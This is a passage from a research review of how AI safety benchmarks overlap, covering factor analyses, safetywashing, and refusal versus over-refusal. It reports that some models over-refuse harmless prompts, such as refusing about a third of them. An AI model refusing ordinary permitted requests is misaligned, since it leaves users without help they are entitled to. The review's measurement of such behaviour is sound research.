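Pass/fail scoring can make one trait look like two. Suppose a single trait decides every result, with no noise, and a suite has ten easy prompts that 90% of models pass and ten hard ones that 10% pass. Prompts of the same difficulty correlate perfectly, but an easy and a hard prompt correlate at only 0.11, the highest value these pass rates allow. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 11.1, 8.9 and eighteen zeros, which gives an effective dimensionality of 1.98.

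Sha and Zhao likewise estimate that pass/fail data roughly double the effective dimensionality of real benchmarks, and treat the figure as an upper bound. Tetrachoric correlations can correct for this by estimating the correlations between the response strengths behind the passes and fails. They would all be 1 in this example, but they are unstable when only a few models fail an item. Stewart and colleagues compared HarmBench's eigenvalues with those of random pass/fail tables that had the same pass rates. This guards against factors that arise by chance, but not against those that come from difficulty, which appear only when items share a trait and so are absent from the random tables. Item response models handle difficulty better because they estimate each item's difficulty separately.

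### Traits with an optimum

All these methods also assume that more of a trait consistently raises or consistently lowers the chance of passing an item. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this assumption suits capabilities but not propensities, their term for behavioural tendencies such as risk aversion. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model fails by choosing the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one fails by taking the $10.

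They therefore give each item an "ideal band" with a lower end l and an upper end u. The probability of passing is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

which is high inside the band and falls on both sides. If u is infinite, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the bands by applying written rubrics to each item, so a model's estimate does not depend on which other models are in the table. They then used system prompts to push twelve models towards or away from four tendencies. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimates followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or higher.

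Over-refusal does not always require such a model. A stronger tendency to refuse raises the pass rate on harmful requests and lowers it on harmless ones, so a single factor can describe both with loadings of opposite sign. Factor analysis has difficulty with items that penalize both extremes, such as a medical question where a safe answer explains the risks but withholds a dangerous dose. If the tendency to refuse is normally distributed and the ideal band is centred on the average model, the pass rate on such items has a correlation of 0 with the tendency to refuse, even though that tendency determines it. This benchmark and a plain refusal benchmark would then appear unrelated in a factor analysis.

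### Correlation and identity

Two benchmarks can also correlate highly across today's models while measuring different things. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, newer language models may do better on two unrelated safety benchmarks because their developers worked on both. The benchmarks would then correlate across a pool of old and new models even if their scores were unrelated within each generation, just as the prompts correlated across the pool of weak and strong models.

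Sha and Zhao report a correlation whose sign depended on which models were included. MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 well-known ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that correlations between tests also depend on whether their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the test-takers' scores.

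Redundancy is relative to the pool of models tested. If two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.95 across current models, an evaluator can drop one and still rank those models in nearly the same order. But a developer might train the next model on prompts like those in the remaining benchmark, which would raise its score there without improving the behavior that the dropped one tested. Without the dropped benchmark, the evaluator would miss this.

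## How much do AI benchmarks overlap, and do safety benchmarks repeat capability tests?

Most factor analyses of AI benchmarks cover capability tests, such as mathematics problems and reading comprehension, because public leaderboards hold results on them for thousands of models. These analyses show how much tests overlap when researchers simply collect them. Later work has compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score, an idea that comes from these analyses.

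### Early factor analyses

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors (comprehension, language modeling and reasoning) accounted for 82% of the variance. The three-factor solution fit the data poorly (CFI = 0.70, RMSEA = 0.26), with nearly as many tasks as models. Developers often report BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as safety tests, but both had loadings of about 1 on the reasoning factor, as did the mathematics problems.

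Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and omega hierarchical was 0.94. These figures are weaker evidence of a general ability than they appear, because nine of the tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and the researchers had dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. Their planned model, with four abilities under a general one, gave no interpretable solution, so they fitted a different one after seeing the data. They left open whether the general factor was an ability or only achievement, meaning what models had learned in training.

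### Forty-four tasks, eight factors

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on a more varied collection of 44 tasks, ranging from classifying film reviews to answering medical questions. Eight factors explained at least 62% of the variance in every task. The researchers then left out each task in turn and checked how well the others predicted it. Two sentiment tests, SST-2 and IMDB, were the most redundant, along with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA were among the most distinctive.

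A task's format was a poor guide to which factor it loaded on. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions but loaded on different factors, while a summarization task shared a factor with mathematics problems. BBQ had a loading of 0.73 on a factor whose two highest loadings came from tests of whether one sentence follows from another, so it again resembled a test of inference.

The eight factors hardly changed when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models. Eight may still be too many, because the researchers kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a table of 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks would have a first eigenvalue of about 3 by chance. The factor they named "social and ethical judgment" is particularly doubtful, since its strongest loading is only 0.38.

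### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest dataset comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Its second version averaged scores on six benchmarks: MATH, MuSR, GPQA, BBH (a collection of hard reasoning puzzles), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). Using the six scores from 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao calculated an effective dimensionality of 1.66 out of a possible 6.

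BBH and MMLU-Pro overlapped the most, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven narrower groups of models, such as a single model family or size range. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval changed it by 0.30.

Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard dropped the top model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 ranks, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The leaderboard had in effect been counting one signal twice, and removing MMLU-Pro halved that signal's weight. The ranking was also sensitive to weights in general. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, 38% of them produced a different winner. The model that won under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH.

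Overlap also depended on how strong the models were. Among groups of 500 models with similar average scores, effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 for the weakest to 1.40 for fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 for the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers of the strongest models had specialized, some in reasoning and others in knowledge or following instructions. If so, the benchmarks overlap less for someone choosing among leading models than the figure of 1.66 implies.

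A benchmark's list of topics was a poor guide to its breadth. Scores on the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.95, and mathematics and physics correlated at 0.99. The 20 categories in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, reduced to seven groups. BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks without listed categories, had eight or nine dimensions that exceeded chance, though only two or three were reliably reproducible. Drawing 100 of its tasks from one programming library gave almost the same effective dimensionality (18) as drawing them from seven (19). By analogy, a safety suite with separate categories for fraud, drugs and weapons may still test one disposition.

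Hardy and colleagues analyzed results on individual questions from over 4,000 of these models. They compared six factor structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every item and each benchmark also has its own factor. Scores on the general factor rose with model size, measured in parameters, and did so consistently across the people and organizations that had submitted models.

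Local dependence remained under all six structures, and items from different benchmarks were more closely related than any of the structures implied. Differences between model submitters explained about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for model architecture. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models on the general factor instead of the published average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

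### Overlapping tests or shared training?

A dominant factor can arise because tests measure much the same thing, or because training improves different abilities together, such as knowledge of law and knowledge of chemistry.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by combining factor analysis with scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models grow. Across 4,395 models from the leaderboard, 19 subtasks of BBH had an average correlation of 0.64. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that a model's parameter count would predict. Subtracting them would produce a drop of that size if parameter count explained about 31% of the variance in each subtask. In Kearns's data, it explained between 12% and 52%.

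So size accounts for some of the overlap, but the drop doesn't settle which explanation is right. Two noisy tests of the same ability would also show a drop if that ability grew with size, because subtracting the effect of size removes part of what the tests share but none of their noise. The remaining 0.48 is also ambiguous, because parameter count is a crude measure of training. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text.

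An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Kearns's combined model, which added parameter count and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score, produced two large factors with 41% and 36%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been a stand-in for model size. But a model with the S-shaped relation and no parameter count gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so most of the change seems to come from how the factor model treats scores near the floor and ceiling. The combined model also predicted held-out subtasks slightly better than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

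The effects of post-training, when developers adapt a model after its initial training on text, are better evidence that some of these abilities are separate. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval. These models also scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, though less consistently. The scores would not move in opposite directions if the two benchmarks measured the same thing.

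Some pairs of tests probably correlate because they require similar skills, and others because models are trained on material relevant to both. The Berkeley leaderboard's three categories for simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript correlate at up to 0.84, and they require nearly the same skill. For MMLU-Pro's subjects, shared training is more plausible, since developers train models on text that covers all of them. One could check this by training a model further on legal texts alone and seeing whether its chemistry score changes.

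### Safetywashing

Safety benchmarks might overlap with capability tests for either reason, so a higher score on a safety benchmark may not show progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They measured how closely each of a range of safety benchmarks tracked general capability.

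They started with scores on 12 capability benchmarks for 26 chat models and put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Each model's value on this component was its capabilities score, which ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model in the examples they list. They then took each safety benchmark, reversed the scoring where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capabilities score. Some of the results were:

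| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, enough context | Answering from the passage | 0.77 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 |
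| BBQ, too little context | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The list includes QuALITY because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do, but its scores correlated more strongly with capability than most capability benchmarks did with one another.

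More capable models did better on the half of BBQ where the passage contained the answer, and slightly worse on the half where the right response was to say that the answer is unknown. BBQ's creators had included the answerable questions for comparison with the others, yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers cited scores on them as evidence of safety.

How much a safety benchmark overlaps with capability tests can depend as much on its scoring rule as on its questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that answers 60% correctly and always states 60%. But on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, the first gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24, where lower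 is better. They differ because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

With 26 models, the smaller correlations are imprecise. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to stop a model from refusing) is −0.31, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.62 to 0.08. The strong correlations are clearly different from zero. The interval for ETHICS, for example, runs from about 0.63 to 0.92. But even the strong correlations partly reflect what developers have done so far. If developers gave their most capable models the most safety training, any benchmark affected by that training would correlate with capability. If they began to remove dangerous knowledge from those models, WMDP's negative correlation could weaken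 or turn positive.

### What later work changed

Like the jailbreak results, scores on several later benchmarks of behavior have correlated only weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents use dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity. Its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with ratings from LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

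Some apparent links between safety and capability scores have largely disappeared in larger samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that one measure correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models but at 0.16 across twenty. The audit also found that the link with capability depended on which metric the evaluator took from a benchmark, much as it does for calibration.

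*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.84 with cultural sensitivity and at −0.47 with attack success rate. After removing each model's average and each language's average, the correlations fell to 0.23 and −0.03. A model that did better on MMLU in one language than those averages would predict was therefore no harder to attack in that language. This doesn't contradict the safetywashing results, because removing each model's average also removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues were studying.

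*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzed benchmarks at the level of individual questions. It fitted an item response model with several traits to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, with over 34,000 questions in all. Six of the benchmarks were reasoning tests and ten came from Ai2's own safety suite, but the statistical model was not given these categories. Two dimensions dominated, and they matched general reasoning and safety. The table gives the correlation of some benchmarks with each dimension. The signs for the safety dimension are flipped here because it came out reversed, and the direction of a dimension is arbitrary in such models.

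| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| StrongReject | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| WMDP | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Scores on BBQ and WMDP correlated with reasoning ability rather than safety, one positively and the other negatively. One BBQ question, for example, describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before it can show any age bias. BBQ's effect on a current leaderboard may be small. Among the six leading models in the November 2025 HELM Safety results, BBQ scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, which can shift an average of five scores by at most 0.012.

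Other benchmarks measured both safety and reasoning. In WildJailbreak, 2,000 harmful prompts mostly measured safety, while 250 harmless ones mostly measured reasoning. HarmBench's ordinary requests mostly measured safety and its copyright items mostly measured reasoning, which fits the argument that a model's response to the copyright items depends largely on what it has memorized. Using both dimensions, Ai2 correctly predicted 79% of responses not used to fit its statistical model, compared with 70% under the assumption that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark.

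The name "safety" is too broad for the first dimension, which is probably close to a tendency to refuse. The six benchmarks that correlated with it at 0.84 or more all consist largely of harmful requests or jailbreaks. Ai2 cautions that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. Results are less consistent across a wider range of safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance across the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, and Desai and colleagues found less agreement among safety benchmarks with the same label than among capability benchmarks.

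### Why following capability is not the same as being narrow

A safety benchmark can largely track general capability or cover only a small part of safety, and either fault can occur without the other. HarmBench has little to do with general reasoning, but it tests only whether models refuse. A suite of ETHICS, TruthfulQA and the answerable half of BBQ would touch on morality, honesty and fairness, but its average would mostly rank models by capability.

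In Messick's terms, the second suite has construct-irrelevant variance if its scores are meant to reflect how models behave. Ren and colleagues describe the mistake as a jangle fallacy, the belief that two measures differ because they have different names. HarmBench, as a measure of overall safety, has the problem of construct underrepresentation. A table of scores can reveal construct-irrelevant variance if it includes capability tests. Finding underrepresentation requires comparing the suite's content with a description of what it is supposed to cover, because the table has no column for a missing facet.

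A high correlation with capability isn't always a fault in a safety benchmark. If a medical assistant gives dangerous advice because it confuses two drugs, a more capable model will be safer, and a good test of drug safety should show this. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still follow capability. In that case, they advise safety researchers to work on something else, because the problem will probably shrink as models improve. WMDP adds little new information about how the models differ, because its correlation of −0.88 with capability makes its ranking of them almost as predictable from capability tests as QuALITY's. Ren and colleagues still consider it safe from safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it.

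A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Scores assigned by coin flips would also have a correlation near 0. HarmBench still tests refusal after an evaluator adjusts its scores for capability, but adding more question-answering tests to a suite to broaden its coverage may only make its average a more reliable measure of capability.

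## How many distinct things do safety benchmarks measure?

The "safety" dimension in Ai2's analysis came from benchmarks that mostly test refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied a more varied set of eight, which also covers over-refusal, health requests and truthfulness. They sent 5,255 prompts, once each, to up to 192 language models. They then removed unanswered prompts and those on which every model got the same result, leaving 5,067. The last column of the table shows which factor each benchmark loaded on.

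| Benchmark | Items | What a model has to do | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refuse harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refuse harmful requests | Fine-tuned judge model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Refuse harmful requests in unusual styles | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answer harmless requests that look harmful | Judge model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
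| TruthfulQA | 817 | Avoid common misconceptions | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refuse harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refuse harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handle risky health requests | String matching | Contextual harm |

OR-Bench-Hard is the most difficult part of a collection of 80,000 prompts for testing over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) introduced.

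### One factor, two or three

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate item response model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models that had a valid score for every item.

A single factor explains 47% of the variance in these estimates and fits poorly (RMSEA = 0.32). Two factors explain 69% (CFI = 0.88). Three explain 77%, with a CFI of 0.97, which is above the usual standard of 0.95.

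HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are at one end of the first factor, refusal strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard is at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank models in much the same way. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm correlates with it at 0.65.

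Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list Do-Not-Answer as a refusal benchmark, but it loads with TruthfulQA, and the two correlate at 0.52. If its classifier also accepts answers that correct a false premise, Do-Not-Answer would reward some of the same behavior as TruthfulQA. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who added Do-Not-Answer to HarmBench as a second test of refusal would get a rather different ranking of models.

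The evidence for a third factor is weaker than the evidence for a second. A version of parallel analysis based on principal components keeps only two factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also skipped the first stage and fitted models with one to four traits directly to the individual responses. They tested each one on responses from language models it had not seen. A second trait improved the log-likelihood of those responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, was best with two traits. The researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

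Two of the three factors also depend on only two benchmarks each, so each factor reflects little more than the correlation between its two benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in their summary for a general audience that they named the factors by looking at the loadings and that the names need more validation.

"Contextual harm" is the most doubtful of the three, since it may only reflect string matching, which searches a response for stock refusal phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this method can overcount or undercount refusals. String matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but a judge model put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, string matching gave 7.0% and the judge gave 11.5%. A model's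 phrasing would affect its scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which alone could make the two correlate.

### What happens to the average

An unweighted average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard seems balanced, since it includes both refusal and over-refusal. Put all three on the same scale, with a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is

3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) = 1.90

and the covariance of OR-Bench-Hard with the sum is 1 − 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.44. The average therefore correlates at −0.44 / √1.90, or −0.32, with OR-Bench-Hard, and at between 0.81 and 0.89 with the other two. A model that answers more harmless requests tends to get a lower average, even though one of the three benchmarks rewards exactly that.

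Dropping SORRY-Bench as redundant would restore the balance, but the HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard scores would then largely cancel out when averaged. The average correlates with each benchmark at only about 0.4, close to the value calculated earlier for two facets with a correlation of −0.7.

Alpha for the three benchmarks is −0.87. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that over-refusal counts as a success, raises it to 0.91. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend checking that the parts of an average correlate positively, and they found that 25 prompts reproduced the model ranking much better after the reversal. But the reversed average measures strictness. It would be a perverse safety score, because a model could raise it by refusing to explain how to kill a Docker process. When two desirable behaviors conflict, it is better to report a separate score for each.

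The full set of eight benchmarks has similar problems. The mean correlation between them is only 0.10, which gives an alpha of 0.47. Some pairs, such as AHB and TruthfulQA (−0.56), correlate negatively for less obvious reasons.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found a more extreme case of cancellation in aiXamine, a public leaderboard whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure refusal, and two use moderation classifiers to check a model's output for harmful content. *SSP-Bench* compared the leaderboard's model rankings with rankings on newly generated harmful prompts, using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average of the seven refusal tests gave a τ of 0.670. Adding the two moderation tests reduced it to −0.016, so the published safety score had no detectable relation to whether models refused the new prompts.

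### How firm is the trade-off?

*SSP-Bench* provides further evidence of the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Models that handled more of its harmful prompts safely also refused more of its harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The table shows results for some of the models, in percent, with a plain average added.

| Model | Safe on harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts | Average |
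|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.9 | 97.7 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 95.0 |

Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek R1 have almost the same average score, but Claude 3.5 refuses about a third of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 gives unsafe responses to almost a third of the harmful ones. This trade-off tends to hold across models, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 do well on both measures, so developers can partly avoid it.

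In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones. A trade-off would make the correlation clearly negative. Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and still complied with 12% of the toxic ones, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B did each less than 1% of the time. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

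That conclusion is too strong for their data. Their two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). If 0.36 is roughly the reliability of the compliance rates, a true correlation of −0.70 would appear as about −0.42 (−0.70 × √0.36). With 21 models, the 95% interval around the observed −0.03 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which just includes −0.42. Including weak models may also mask a trade-off, because a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones will do badly on both measures. The studies do agree that neither rate can substitute for the other.

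HELM Safety uses XSTest to measure over-refusal. Among ten models, XSTest scores correlated negatively (τ = −0.511) with safety on the new harmful prompts in *SSP-Bench*. Yet HELM Safety's overall average correlated positively with safety on those prompts (τ = 0.600), almost as strongly as HarmBench alone (τ = 0.644). XSTest has little effect on how the average ranks models because its scores hardly vary between them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* likewise found that the models it screened refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 15% to 45% on FalseReject, a newer over-refusal benchmark.

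### Three saturated datasets and HarmBench

Four of HELM Safety's datasets test refusal: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues asked whether any of them measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They could test this only on HarmBench, where the suite's 81 models had a mean pass rate of 0.67, because the other three are saturated, with mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94.

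Saturated datasets still contain some information. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam, compared with 19 on HarmBench. Their item response model still gave those 67 a wide range of trait estimates. But a model scoring 0.957 fails about 43 of the 1,000 prompts and one scoring 0.999 fails a single prompt, so their ordering depends entirely on a small number of failures. Stanford AIMS Lab marks even HarmBench as saturated, presumably because the best models score close to its maximum.

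Most of the information HELM Safety provides about refusal in the models on its leaderboard therefore comes from one of its four refusal datasets.

### More than one trait in HarmBench

HarmBench has three types of item. The version that Stewart and colleagues analyzed has 199 direct requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. They held out a fifth of the responses and compared statistical models by their log-loss on that fifth. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 0.67 would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

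| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with one trait | 1 | 0.322 |
| One trait for each type of item | 3 | 0.258 |
| One trait for each category of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-trait model, which based its traits on the three types of item, did better than the best one-trait model on all five random choices of hidden responses. Models that could assign items freely to between two and ten traits scored about 0.28, which was better than the one-trait model but worse than the three-trait model.

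A single trait, together with each item's difficulty and other properties, accounts for most of the reduction in log-loss, from about 0.63 to 0.322. One trait is clearly not enough, though, because two more reduce the log-loss by a further 0.064.

Stewart and colleagues also report a log-loss of 0.470 for an ordinary two-parameter model with one trait, which makes the case for several traits look much stronger than it is. A simpler one-trait model, with the same discrimination for all items, reached 0.330. The two-parameter model includes the simpler one as a special case, so it should fit the responses used for estimation at least as well. Judging by the published fit statistics, it fitted them far worse, with a log-loss of about 0.47 against 0.31. The estimation probably failed, and 0.322 is the fair figure for comparison.

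### How much is due to copyright?

The three traits correlate as follows:

| | Direct requests | Requests in context | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1 | | |
| Requests in context | 0.785 | 1 | |
| Copyright | 0.451 | 0.603 | 1 |

The copyright items differ from the rest, as one would expect if a model's responses to them depend mainly on which texts it memorized. The difference also appears in the correlations between the seven categories of harm. Copyright correlates with the other six, such as cybercrime and misinformation, at 0.34 to 0.64, while those six mostly correlate with each other at 0.65 to 0.85.

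Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison. Separate traits for direct requests and requests in context gave a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for one trait, and again did better on all five random choices of hidden responses. The copyright items therefore don't explain the whole advantage, but the remaining 0.015 is only about a quarter of the 0.064 found with them included. It is also less certain, because the one-trait model in this comparison was the ordinary two-parameter model, which apparently failed on the full set. The researchers do not claim to have found two distinct constructs.

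A study of multilingual prompts gives more support to the idea of a single tendency to refuse. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, which has prompts in 18 categories of harm and ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above their threshold of 3 for treating the data as one-dimensional. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models run at different settings, so the effective sample is smaller than 61.

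These results are compatible with the HarmBench audit. Smaller factors can improve predictions even when the first factor is dominant, and HarmBench's categories also correlate strongly when copyright is excluded. Declining to reproduce protected text is a different behavior from refusing dangerous requests. The evidence suggests that refusing dangerous requests is close to one tendency across topics, with some variation in how models handle requests embedded in a longer context.

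### Differences between developers

If HarmBench measured one trait, two models with the same level of that trait would have the same chance of passing each item, whoever built them. Psychometricians check this by looking for differential item functioning, in which equally able test-takers from different groups pass an item at different rates. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on estimated refusal ability.

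When models were matched on a single overall trait, 13 of the 398 items showed a clear difference between the developers. When models were matched separately on direct requests, requests in context and copyright items, only one item did. With a second statistical method, the counts were 17 and two, respectively.

Averaging can create such differences. Suppose one developer's models are better at withholding song lyrics. If they have the same overall score as another developer's models, they must do worse on something else, such as phishing requests. The lyrics items will then seem to favour the first developer and the phishing items the second, although neither kind would seem to favour a developer if scored alone.

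But this explanation may not account for everything. The counts of 13 and one use a strict cutoff to account for the large number of items tested. With a separate cutoff for each item, 94 items showed a difference under the single trait and 50 under the three traits. Chance would produce about 20. Stewart and colleagues also caution that the separate trait estimates come from the same items being tested, so they can hide real differences between developers. Cybercrime items still showed a few clear differences when matched on their own category.

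### Too narrow or too mixed?

Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench collapses distinct behaviors into one score. This problem is different from construct underrepresentation, but a benchmark can have both. All three of HarmBench's traits concern declining a request for text, so splitting its score into three adds no information about planted instructions, private data or honest reporting.

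Whether HarmBench's mix of items or its narrowness matters more depends on what it is meant to measure. It is too mixed to be a clean measure of refusing dangerous requests, because a quarter of its items test something else, but the damage is moderate. If the three traits vary equally across models, the correlations above imply that HarmBench's total correlates at 0.93 with the trait for direct requests, 0.91 with the one for requests in context, and 0.72 with the one for copyright. Ranking models by their total is therefore a decent guide to which models refuse dangerous requests, but a poor guide to which protect copyright. HarmBench is too narrow to measure safety in general, and removing the copyright items would make it slightly narrower.

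Benchmarks in a suite can also duplicate each other even when each one measures more than one thing. For example, two benchmarks might each contain 100 requests for weapons information and 100 requests for song lyrics. Assume that how a model handles one kind of request is unrelated to how it handles the other. The benchmarks' total scores will still correlate strongly across models, because both add up the same two tendencies in the same proportions. An evaluator could drop one benchmark and lose little, but would still need to split the other into two scores, because a model's score on one half would not predict its score on the other.

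HarmBench's correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench is compatible with the evidence that HarmBench measures several traits. The version of HarmBench that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used had 296 items, which suggests that they had left out the copyright requests. About two thirds of the remaining items are direct requests, and one third are requests in context. Because the traits for these two kinds of request correlate at 0.785, the total score would correlate at 0.98 with the trait for direct requests alone. The extra trait helps to predict responses to individual items but hardly changes the ranking, so another benchmark of direct requests could easily agree with HarmBench.

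### Scorers, cutoffs and models

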